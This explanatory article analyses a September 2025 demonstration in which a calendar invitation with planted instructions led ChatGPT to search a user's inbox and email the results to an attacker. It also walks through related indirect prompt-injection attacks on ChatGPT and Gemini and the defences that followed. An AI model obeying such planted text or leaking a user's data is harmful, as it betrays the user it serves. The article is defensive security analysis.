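# Eito Miyamura's September 2025 demonstration that a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT leak emails

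## What ChatGPT could reach in September 2025, and why that was risky

On 12 September 2025, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security start-up EdisonWatch, posted a video in which a calendar invitation made ChatGPT search a user's email and send what it found to an attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the attacker needed to know only the victim's email address, and the victim did not have to accept the invitation. The attack was staged, with no real victim, and it depended on Developer Mode, a beta setting in which the user still had to approve ChatGPT's actions.

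### How ChatGPT reaches an inbox

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open an inbox without a tool, which is a function in another program. It requests the tool by writing the tool's name and any details the tool requires. OpenAI used the name "connectors" (later "apps") for the links that let ChatGPT read from other services, such as Gmail, and in some cases act in them.

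If a company has linked ChatGPT to its document store and an employee asks about the quarterly plan, the model picks a tool named "search" from a list of tool names and descriptions. In the example in OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, the request contains little more than the tool's name and the query "What is the quarterly plan?" The document store returns a list of matching documents, and the model can then call another tool, "fetch", to get the full text of one of them. That text is added to the model's context window, which also holds the employee's question and OpenAI's own instructions. The model generates its answer from everything in the context window, so the document's author has supplied part of its input.

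Until late 2024, developers had to build a separate link for almost every pairing of an AI product with an outside service. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, proposed a common standard in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, the outside service runs a program called a server. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) explained in a note of the same title that the server gives the model a list of tools it can call. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic likens MCP to a USB-C port because one kind of plug fits many devices.

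Anthropic originally designed MCP so that the desktop version of its chatbot, Claude, could open local files and run simple tools, as Olvera (2025) recounted in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*. Within a year, hundreds of MCP servers linked AI systems to products ranging from smart-home devices to security software. Authentication, the check that a request comes from someone entitled to the account, was added to the protocol later, and many servers were slow to adopt it. Better authentication would not have stopped Miyamura's attack, because the user in the demonstration had already given ChatGPT permission to open the mailbox.

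### Two releases, four weeks apart

ChatGPT could read Gmail and Calendar before Developer Mode existed, but press reports on the demonstration often treated the two OpenAI releases as one. HotHardware's *Warning*, for instance, attributed the attack to a vulnerability in MCP and treated access to Gmail and Calendar as part of MCP.

In mid-August 2025 OpenAI gave paying subscribers its own connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts for use in ordinary chats. Once a user had linked the accounts, ChatGPT could consult them automatically, even if the question did not mention Gmail; asking about the week ahead might be enough. Carnegie Mellon University advises its ChatGPT users to turn off this automatic use and avoid activating every connector by default, to reduce the risk of prompt injection and data leaks. But these connectors could not send email. ChatGPT's built-in tools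 had mostly been limited to reading and fetching, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode*.

Developer Mode, which OpenAI released on 10 September, changed that. Users could now add MCP tools of their choice, and those tools could perform write actions (changing, creating or sending something). The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* reported that the beta was open at launch to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. Those plans cost $20 and $200 a month. Customers with Team workspaces complained in the forum thread *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT* that they still had only search and fetch. InfoQ reported that OpenAI had extended the mode to Business, Enterprise and Education accounts by October.

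In one sequence of OpenAI's launch video for the new tools, described by VentureBeat, ChatGPT issued a refund through the payment company Stripe and then used Zapier, a service that automates work across other applications, to post a message about it in the workplace chat program Slack. The tools are appealing because a user can ask for an outcome and the model will combine tools from different companies to achieve it, but an attacker can use the same ability.

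OpenAI's guide to the feature, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, called it "powerful but dangerous" and said it was for developers who knew how to configure and test connectors safely. It told them to watch for prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious MCP servers that try to steal information. The warning has barely changed since, except that OpenAI now writes "apps" instead of "connectors" and has put an "Elevated risk" label at the top of the page.

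Developer mode was described as "for developers", but anyone paying $20 a month could turn it on. In a company workspace, an administrator controls employees' access to new tools, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* presents as a way to keep ordinary users from adding unvetted integrations. Individual subscribers have no administrator to do this. On Hacker News, under a link that meetpateltech posted as *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, Willison wrote, "Wow this is dangerous". He granted that the feature came with plenty of warnings, but doubted that people would take much notice of them, or that most of those experimenting with MCP understood how prompt injection works.

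### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

The risks in OpenAI's warning require different precautions. Installing tools only from trusted companies helps against malicious servers, but it helps very little against prompt injection, because hostile text can arrive through a legitimate tool. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide to MCP servers that if an attacker can place text in the data a tool returns, trusting the tool's developer "does not make this safe". In Miyamura's demonstration, the hostile text came in an invitation, which the calendar showed as it normally would.

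The weakness lies in how the model handles text. Conventional software can keep commands separate from the data they work on. For example, programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL into a web form and have the database run it, which is known as SQL injection. Developers solved this problem by passing the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

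No equivalent remedy exists for language models, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. OpenAI's instructions, the user's question and the text of an invitation are all part of the same sequence. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling outside material as data or training the model to give priority to its proper instructions, but the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data. David C concludes that, with current models, prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. A user therefore cannot rely on the model's ability to recognise malicious instructions as a security barrier.

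In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI will read, such as an email or an invitation, and the AI follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the AI system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview.

Miyamura called the text in his invitation a "jailbreak prompt", a term that has caused some confusion. A jailbreak is text written to make a model act against its rules. The user usually writes it, perhaps to get a recipe for napalm, and the result embarrasses the company that made the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The injected request doesn't have to break any general rule, since users often have legitimate reasons to ask a model to search a mailbox or send an email. The two can overlap, because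 an attacker may use a jailbreaker's phrasing to get an injected instruction past a model's training. But Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complained that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they see no harm to themselves in a model that embarrasses its vendor.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, used that June 2025 article to set out when such an attack can become a theft. He named three capabilities whose combination he called the lethal trifecta:

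- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off, which security specialists call exfiltration.

An email account contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. As Willison put it, an attacker "can literally email your LLM and tell it what to do". A stranger's invitation can also appear in a calendar before the owner accepts it. The August connectors therefore already met two of the three conditions. Developer Mode let users meet the third by adding a tool that sends email.

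ChatGPT was not safe before Developer Mode either, because Willison's third condition covers more than sending mail. A tool that can load a web address can also leak data by including it in the address. Developer Mode added a far more direct route, which OpenAI could not easily close. Willison wrote that when researchers found holes of this kind in finished products, the vendor usually responded by blocking the particular route the data took. A vendor cannot do this for a combination of tools it did not choose, and MCP encourages people to combine tools from many sources. He advised users to avoid combining the three capabilities altogether. That is sound security advice, but it rules out much of what people want from an assistant, because one that reads and answers mail has all three by design.

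OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* similarly describes looking for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick a system with all three capabilities, but he also pointed out that models do not respond the same way every time. A user can check for the trifecta to see whether theft is possible, but neither scheme predicts how often an attack will succeed, which depends on the model, the wording of the attack and any safeguards around the tools.

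### Earlier warnings

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated a similar email theft in May 2023, using ChatGPT plugins, an earlier system for linking the chatbot to outside services. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how ChatGPT opened a web page containing his instructions through one plugin, read the user's latest email through Zapier's plugin, and sent out a summary by loading a web address he controlled. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working attack he had seen that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

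Zapier responded by requiring the user's confirmation. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to go further and, by default, prevent one plugin from triggering another. He also argued that users should see which plugin ChatGPT was about to use and what data it would send. Developer Mode let users inspect that data and, by default, asked them to approve write actions, but chaining tools together was by then a selling point.

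Eight weeks before Miyamura's video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same problem with emails. On 17 July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser, run code and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), reach outside data through connectors. Altman said it was risky to have the agent deal with the night's emails without asking any follow-up questions. LADbible quoted him as warning that a hostile message among them could end up "tricking the model into leaking your data". He recommended giving the agent only the access a task required. For example, it would need the calendar to arrange a group dinner but not to buy clothes. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reported that he also advised against using it for important tasks or with much personal information.

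OpenAI already had a report of a working attack when Altman gave his warning. The security company Radware had sent it on 18 June, according to heise online's *ShadowLeak*. Hidden instructions in an email caused ChatGPT's deep research agent, a tool for long research tasks, to collect personal data from the inbox and send it to a web address that Radware controlled. The researchers took a long time to get past the model's defences, which is some evidence that the defences helped. OpenAI fixed the flaw about six weeks after the report, so it was probably still open when Altman spoke, and heise online criticised him for not mentioning it. Companies commonly keep quiet about a flaw until they have fixed it, but launching a new agent with email access in the meantime seems harder to defend.

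According to SecurityWeek, the security firm SafeBreach showed in August that a calendar invitation could also make Google's Gemini assistant leak a user's emails. OpenAI marked Radware's report as resolved on 3 September and released Developer Mode a week later.

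## How the calendar invitation led ChatGPT to send out emails

Miyamura and other Oxford computer science graduates founded EdisonWatch, which sells software that businesses use to monitor their AI tools and enforce rules on what those tools may do with company data. The demonstration was EdisonWatch's own work, though some reports attributed it to Oxford University. The founders' degrees are the university's only link to it.

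A company in that business gains from alarm about AI assistants, so its publicity needs more checking than its video. *Gmail hit by AI prompt injection attack via calendar* (Gülen, 2025) reproduced Miyamura's post, which contained the line "All you need? The victim's email address." VPNHub's *Google Calendar invites can trigger ChatGPT data leaks* reports that he called this the "craziest part" in the video. But the attack had several stages, most of which depended on something the victim had set up or would do.

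### From the invitation to the outgoing email

The attacker first created a calendar event and invited the victim's email address to it. The event contained instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and send it to an address the attacker had chosen. No ChatGPT setting could have prevented this stage, because it involved only the attacker's and victim's calendars.

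The event then had to appear in the victim's calendar. Some reports, though not those in SecurityWeek and HotHardware, wrongly said that the victim had to accept the invitation first. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, explains that a setting determines whether Google Calendar displays an invitation before the user responds. The user can choose to show invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to by email.

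Either of the stricter settings would have kept a stranger's event off the calendar, and Gülen reported that Google recommends the known-senders setting. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default, partly because Google warns that the known-senders setting can show senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That setting also doesn't block invitations from a colleague, a former partner or anyone else the victim has already corresponded with.

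Nothing further happened until the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day. An attacker can expect a regular user to make this ordinary request sooner or later, but it had to cover the date of the malicious event. ChatGPT would not see an event on Friday if it looked up only Monday's. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) makes the same point about the Gemini attacks, in which activation depended on the assistant retrieving the event and "isn't guaranteed". The victim would also have been safe if they had noticed the strange event in their calendar and deleted it first.

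Once ChatGPT had retrieved the event, its context window contained both the victim's request and the planted text. The attack then depended on the model following the planted text, which it might not have done. This stage is the hardest to assess from outside, because a video of one successful run doesn't show how many runs failed.

ChatGPT next searched the victim's inbox, which it could do only if the victim had connected an email account as well as a calendar. Searching counts as reading, and Developer Mode did not ask the user to approve tools marked as read-only, so private emails could enter the context window before the victim had approved anything. If the victim had connected only a calendar, no emails would have leaked, but the planted text could still have influenced ChatGPT's answer.

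Up to this point the emails had gone only to ChatGPT, which the victim had authorised to read them. To get them to the attacker, ChatGPT needed a tool that could send email. Glama's *The Lethal Trifecta* (2025) describes the same pattern with financial records, and that theft also ends with the AI calling an email tool. Developer Mode let users switch individual tools on and off, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*. If the victim had switched off the sending tool and kept the search tool, ChatGPT could still have prepared them for the day but could not have emailed anyone. If the sending tool was on, the last barrier was ChatGPT's request for permission to send the message.

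### Which tools Miyamura used

Miyamura's post doesn't establish whether ChatGPT read the calendar and emails through Developer Mode or through OpenAI's own Google connectors. The post suggests Developer Mode, since Miyamura began with OpenAI's release of full MCP support that Wednesday and said it allowed ChatGPT to connect to Gmail, Calendar and other services. But OpenAI's own connectors had been able to read Gmail and Google Calendar since August. Some coverage emphasized those connectors, while SecurityWeek emphasized Developer Mode.

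According to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the video showed ChatGPT searching private emails and forwarding data to an outside account. OpenAI's own connectors could not send email at the time, so ChatGPT almost certainly forwarded the data using a tool added through Developer Mode. It may have read the emails through the same tool or through OpenAI's connectors. Either way, the attack as shown required Developer Mode, so a subscriber who had linked Gmail in August and changed nothing since was not exposed to it.

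The video is good evidence that the attack was possible in September 2025, but Miyamura did not publish the names of the tools, the version of the model, the number of attempts or a success rate. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the planted text worked nearly every time or once in fifty tries, or whether a later model would have resisted it.

### How far "all you need" is true

Miyamura's line accurately describes what the attacker had to know. The attacker needed no password, no access to the victim's computer and no malicious software. But the victim needed to have connected both email and calendar, turned on Developer Mode and added a tool that could send email. The victim also had to select those tools from a menu, as OpenAI requires for each conversation, and then approve the outgoing message. Few people can have met all of these conditions, since Developer Mode was a beta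 feature for paying subscribers and had been released only two days earlier.

The conditions protect people less than one might expect from how many there are, though. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can extend such an attack to more people with almost no extra effort by sending more invitations. The attacker does not have to find out who uses Developer Mode, because invitations to people who don't use it fail harmlessly, and one success among thousands may be enough. The conditions therefore limited how many people were at risk, but would do so less as OpenAI extended the feature to more accounts.

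People who had turned the feature on had even less protection. Anyone using ChatGPT to manage appointments and answer mail had to connect their calendar and email accounts and add a tool for sending email, so their only remaining safeguards were the calendar setting, the model's own resistance to the attack and the confirmation step.

### What the user had to approve

OpenAI's current guide to Developer Mode describes the feature as it is in 2026, but VentureBeat reported the same confirmation rules in the week of the release. By default, ChatGPT asked for confirmation before every write action. It treated a tool as read-only if the tool was labelled that way, and treated all other tools as able to write. The user could expand the request to see exactly what ChatGPT would send to the tool. For an email, that would normally include the recipient's address and the message, so a victim who looked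 would have had a good chance of noticing a stranger's address.

The user could also tell ChatGPT to remember their approval of a particular tool for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT asked again in a new conversation or after the user refreshed the page. The report on MEXC said users had to give approval "for each session", which is roughly true if they tell ChatGPT to remember it.

Both rules leave gaps. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to answer a routine email, approves the message and has the approval remembered, then asks in the same conversation about the day's appointments. If the calendar contains text planted by an attacker, ChatGPT can send the attacker's email through the same tool without asking for approval again. OpenAI's guide advises users to have approvals remembered only for applications they know and trust to act unsupervised. But even if the mail service is trustworthy,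 the user would also need to trust everything ChatGPT reads before using it.

ChatGPT also relies on each tool's developer to apply the read-only label correctly, which is a separate weakness. If a developer wrongly labelled a sending tool as read-only, ChatGPT would use it without requesting confirmation. Treating unlabelled tools as capable of writing is the safer default, but it does not catch false labels. Nothing suggests that Miyamura relied on either weakness.

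Miyamura did not expect the confirmation to help much. "Decision fatigue is a real thing," he told SecurityWeek, predicting that ordinary people would trust the AI and "click approve, approve, approve". EdisonWatch has a commercial interest in this argument, since it promises an end to "approve fatigue" on the page for its free security tool, *OpenEdison*.

The best measurements of how often users approve an AI's requests come from a different product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which used to ask its users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful user would have approved them too, so the high approval rate does not prove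 carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code put to them, which suggests that they read some requests and hardly look at others.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them which part of their behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the approval request contained a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

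These results support Miyamura's prediction but only partly support his explanation. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had seen too few requests to be tired of them. Most of the failure seems to come from people not examining such requests at all. This weakens the defence of ChatGPT's confirmations more than fatigue would, because Miyamura's victim might have seen only one request all morning.

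The experiment is an imperfect guide to how ChatGPT users would respond. Someone who has asked only for help with the day's schedule may find a request to email a stranger odd, and may notice it more easily than a programmer notices one bad command among many. The testers also knew they were in a test environment and had no private data to lose. But they were professionals, unlike many ChatGPT subscribers. Anthropic had its own reasons to publish, since it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. No comparable figure exists for ChatGPT's confirmations. They would probably stop some attacks of this kind, but a large share of users would probably approve the request.

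### The earlier attack on Gemini

Miyamura's demonstration is much less well documented than the work on Gemini by Or Yair of SafeBreach, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University and Stav Cohen of the Technion. They described 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile versions and on Google Assistant, published the planted text and recorded their demonstrations on video. They used only their own accounts. The attacker placed instructions in the title of an invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document, and the attack began when the user asked Gemini about events, emails or files.

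Gemini's central model takes the user's request and hands parts of it to separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on. As a safeguard, only the central model may start another agent, so the calendar agent could not open a window in the user's home by itself. The researchers got around this by putting an instruction in the event's title, which the calendar agent passed back to the central model. The instruction was to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then act. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the day's events, Gemini opened the windows. With similar invitations, the researchers had it turn on a boiler, delete an appointment and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

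In the paper, calendar invitations made Gemini leak the titles of six meetings by adding them to a web address and opening it in the browser. The theft of email data started from a malicious email and obtained the subject line of one message. SecurityWeek, however, listed email theft among the attacks on Gemini that a calendar invitation could carry out.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, a figure that circulated widely. Their own list puts ten of the 14 in that range, which is 71%. They adapted the method from a cybersecurity standard for cars and combined a score for the damage an attack could do with a score for its likelihood. The likelihood score averages six factors:

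- the equipment the attacker needs;
- the attacker's expertise;
- how often the opportunity arises;
- what the attacker must know in advance;
- the time needed to prepare;
- how much the user has to do.

Nearly every attack was rated "very likely" because a computer science graduate with a laptop and the victim's address could prepare it in less than a day. The rating reflects how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often the attack worked on Gemini, so the 73% is not a substitute for the success rate missing from Miyamura's demonstration.

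The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and gave it time to respond before publishing. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its live product. The company responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, tightening its handling of suspicious links and adding classifiers that look for planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of their proposed defences, some similar to Google's, would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower. They assumed that an attacker would then need specialist knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and several months.

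### A calendar attack without a confirmation

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo showed that Google's changes had not stopped this kind of attack. Miggo also used an invitation, but put the instructions in the event's description. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explained that the user only had to ask a question such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and told the user that the slot was free. In many company calendars the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

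Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told BleepingComputer that the method worked despite the changes Google had made after SafeBreach's report, according to Android Authority. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* attributed the attack's success to the planted text reading like something a user might plausibly ask for, since a request to summarise some meetings contains little suspicious wording for a filter to detect. Miggo did not directly test the estimate by Nassi and colleagues, because Google's defences were not the exact combination they had proposed. But the attack does make their view that an attacker would need a cluster of processors look optimistic. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

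Miggo's attack exposed less data than Miyamura's because it reached the calendar but not the mailbox. It was also harder for the victim to stop, since according to CyberInsider it didn't require them to click on anything or approve any permission. Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions the year before, but creating an event evidently did not trigger one. In Developer Mode, a tool that creates events counts as a write action unless its developer has labelled it otherwise, so ChatGPT would have asked the user first by default. OpenAI's rule was better in that it covered more actions, but it still left the decision to a user who might not read the request.

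By September 2025, researchers had already used calendar invitations to take over an assistant, and Rehberger had stolen email through ChatGPT two years earlier. Miyamura told SecurityWeek that the problem was "not unique to OpenAI". His invitation gave an attacker the contents of a mailbox, whereas SafeBreach's had yielded only meeting titles. SecurityWeek also described his demonstration as the first against ChatGPT's new calendar integration. He produced it within two days of Developer Mode's release.

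## What OpenAI did, and which defences address the attack

According to SecurityWeek, EdisonWatch did not report its finding to OpenAI because the weakness was of a known type and not specific to ChatGPT. OpenAI appears never to have commented publicly on the demonstration or released a patch for it. After the video, Developer Mode users therefore still had only OpenAI's written warning and the confirmation before write actions to protect them. OpenAI's later measures dealt with prompt injection in general.

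EdisonWatch's reason is only partly convincing. OpenAI had warned of prompt injection in its guide two days earlier, so it would have learned little about the principle from a report. But researchers often report particular attacks from a known class, as SafeBreach did with its Gemini invitations. The vendor can then test its defences against a working attack.

### What OpenAI could fix in ShadowLeak

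Radware did report ShadowLeak, its attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent, to OpenAI. Radware (2025) announced the attack on 18 September, six days after Miyamura's video and 15 days after OpenAI confirmed a fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* describes how the attacker hid instructions in an email, using white text on a white background or microscopic type. The instructions presented the attacker's web address as an employee directory and told the agent to open it with the victim's full name and address added. The agent did not ask the user for approval, and nothing appeared on the screen. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, said in Insurance Journal that a company "wouldn't even know information was leaving".

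Radware called ShadowLeak a "zero-click" attack that needed no user action. That is a slight exaggeration, since the victim first had to ask the agent to work through their emails, much as Miyamura's victim had to ask about the day ahead. After that request, though, ShadowLeak's victim had no further chance to stop the attack.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Radware's researchers eventually got the attack to work every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that appears to be Radware's and gives a success rate of 50% with one user request. The two figures may come from different versions of the email or the agent. Radware's researchers saw no evidence that real attackers had used the method.

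OpenAI could fix ShadowLeak because it runs the agent's browser and can check an address before the browser opens it. It has since described such a check, called Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party. When Safe Url finds one, OpenAI says, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the model to find another way to do the task.

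In Miyamura's demonstration, ChatGPT sent the data in an ordinary email, through a tool that the user had added for sending email. OpenAI could not treat every message to an outsider as suspicious without making the tool useless, but it could ask the user before sending one, and it already did.

Closing one route for leaking data does not stop the model from following planted text, and another route may still be open. Researchers have kept finding leaks through ChatGPT's connected accounts, including one called ZombieAgent and another that the security firm Check Point reported in September 2026.

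### Training the model to resist

OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* on 22 December 2025, two months after it launched Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It listed calendar invites among the places where an agent might meet hostile instructions. In its hypothetical example, an email made the agent forward tax documents to an attacker when the user had only asked for a summary of unread messages. This matches Miyamura's attack, except that he used a calendar invitation instead of an email.

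OpenAI's main response was to build an automated attacker, a language model that writes attacks and is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack succeeds. The attacker sends hostile text to a simulator, which shows how ChatGPT's agent would reason and act on reading it. The attacker then revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

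In one case, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune that such testing could catch obvious failures but would not "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. Until those limits existed, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

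OpenAI's own tests suggest that training has nevertheless helped a great deal. They use an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which plants instructions in material the model reads through its tools. In August 2026 these indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

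OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that resistance to the indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable widely released model. That cuts the attacker's success rate roughly 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also retired an older prompt-injection test, "Connectors", because recent models score too well on it for the test to distinguish between them.

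These percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments. As TechRepublic points out, they are not the chance that a real attack will succeed. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so the model may do better against GPT-Red than against a human attacker with different methods. Miyamura published no success rate, so nobody can measure the improvement since his demonstration.

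Even a rate of 0.21% matters when attempts take almost no effort. If that rate held for real invitations, and an attacker's invitations reached 5,000 people who had the right tools and asked about the right day, the model would follow the planted text in about ten cases, compared with nearly 190 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who receives one such invitation is much safer with the newer model, but a company with thousands of employees still needs another defence to protect the few for whom the model fails.

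### Limiting what a misled model can do

By March 2026 OpenAI was arguing for that kind of protection itself. It reported that the most effective attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or information. Filters that try to sort hostile text from ordinary text usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compared an AI agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects some customers to deceive the worker. It argued that developers should likewise limit the harm an agent can do when someone deceives it.

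This partly answers Eriksen because it limits what the system may do. How much it helps a particular user depends on which limits OpenAI provides.

OpenAI's mildest measure is the "Elevated risk" label, which it introduced in February 2026 and now applies to Developer Mode among other features. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address a feature's risks. OpenAI also offers these features outside its standard warranties, which leaves more of the risk with the user. The label does not block attacks, but it shows OpenAI's own judgement of the safeguards, because the company has said it will remove the label from a feature once they are good enough for general use.

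Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on the same day, turns off deep research and agent mode. It also restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that ChatGPT cannot pass data to an attacker by loading a live address. On personal accounts, it also blocks write actions that conflict with its protections, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it as an optional setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users did not need it. OpenAI released it first to organisations and, from June, to personal accounts.

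Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it uses fixed rules to remove outward communication, one part of his lethal trifecta, and so doesn't depend on an AI model's decision that an attacker could influence. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode would have stopped Miyamura's attack, but only by removing the feature he was demonstrating. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported that it cannot be on at the same time as Developer Mode. Lockdown Mode therefore suits users who want answers about their calendar and are willing to send their own emails. The planted text can still reach the model and distort its answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will leak. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, and may well do so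 when they want ChatGPT to send something.

The defence that best fits the calendar attack is available only to organisations. OpenAI's June 2026 guidance on apps describes "parameter constraints", which let an administrator limit what the model may enter when it calls a tool. In one example, an email tool accepts only recipients at the company's own domain. That tool would reject an email to the attacker's outside address even if the model followed Miyamura's invitation completely and the employee approved the message without reading it.

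The constraint prevents the employee from using ChatGPT to write to customers unless the administrator approves their domains too. It also covers only the tools to which the administrator applies it. For example, Miggo's attack on Gemini put stolen information in a new calendar event, which a rule about email recipients would not have prevented.

Administrators can also make ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it reads from an app. In the calendar attack, ChatGPT would then have requested permission to search the inbox when the user had asked only about the day's events, which would have given the user an earlier warning. But administrators can loosen the rules too, so that ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions. Individual subscribers with Developer Mode have no administrator to set these limits.

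### EdisonWatch's remedy

EdisonWatch offered its own defence, OpenEdison, on the day of Miyamura's video. OpenEdison is a free gateway, a program that passes requests between an AI system and its MCP servers. One of its developers, 76SlashDolphin (2025), announced it in *Show HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, and wrote that a group of friends had built it after reading Willison's article on the lethal trifecta.

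The gateway is designed on the assumption that an attacker will eventually mislead the model. It labels each tool according to whether it reads private data, brings in untrusted content or communicates externally, and records which kinds the model has used in a session. According to EdisonWatch, once a session has involved both private data and untrusted content, the gateway blocks any call to a tool that communicates externally, and it notifies the user.

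In the calendar case, the user asks ChatGPT about their day, and it reads the calendar through the gateway. The gateway records that ChatGPT has read private data and, because strangers can put text in a calendar, untrusted content. ChatGPT follows the planted instructions and searches the inbox, which the gateway allows. When ChatGPT then tries to email the results, the gateway blocks the call. The gateway does not read the invitation, so the block does not depend on how persuasive the text is.

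This works only if every tool goes through the gateway. If ChatGPT read the calendar and inbox through OpenAI's own connectors and used the gateway only to send the email, the gateway would have no record of the private data or the untrusted content, and would let the message through. Miyamura may have used those connectors for reading, so OpenEdison might not have stopped his attack as he set it up.

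On Hacker News, bradleybuda raised the first objection, that the lethal trifecta is "also the 'productive trifecta'", because useful work needs the same capabilities. The developer, 76SlashDolphin, replied that the gateway starts out very strict and that users can mark a blocked sequence as harmless to allow it in future, but conceded that this could make the gateway too permissive.

That concession matters more for the calendar attack than the reply suggests. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check appointments and answer mail will soon trigger the block, see that the request is legitimate and allow the same sequence of tools that the theft uses. The gateway did not examine the data passing through it, so it could not distinguish a reply to a colleague from a message to an attacker. OpenEdison would then protect this user less than ChatGPT's own confirmation, which shows the recipient each time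 unless the user has told ChatGPT to remember the approval.

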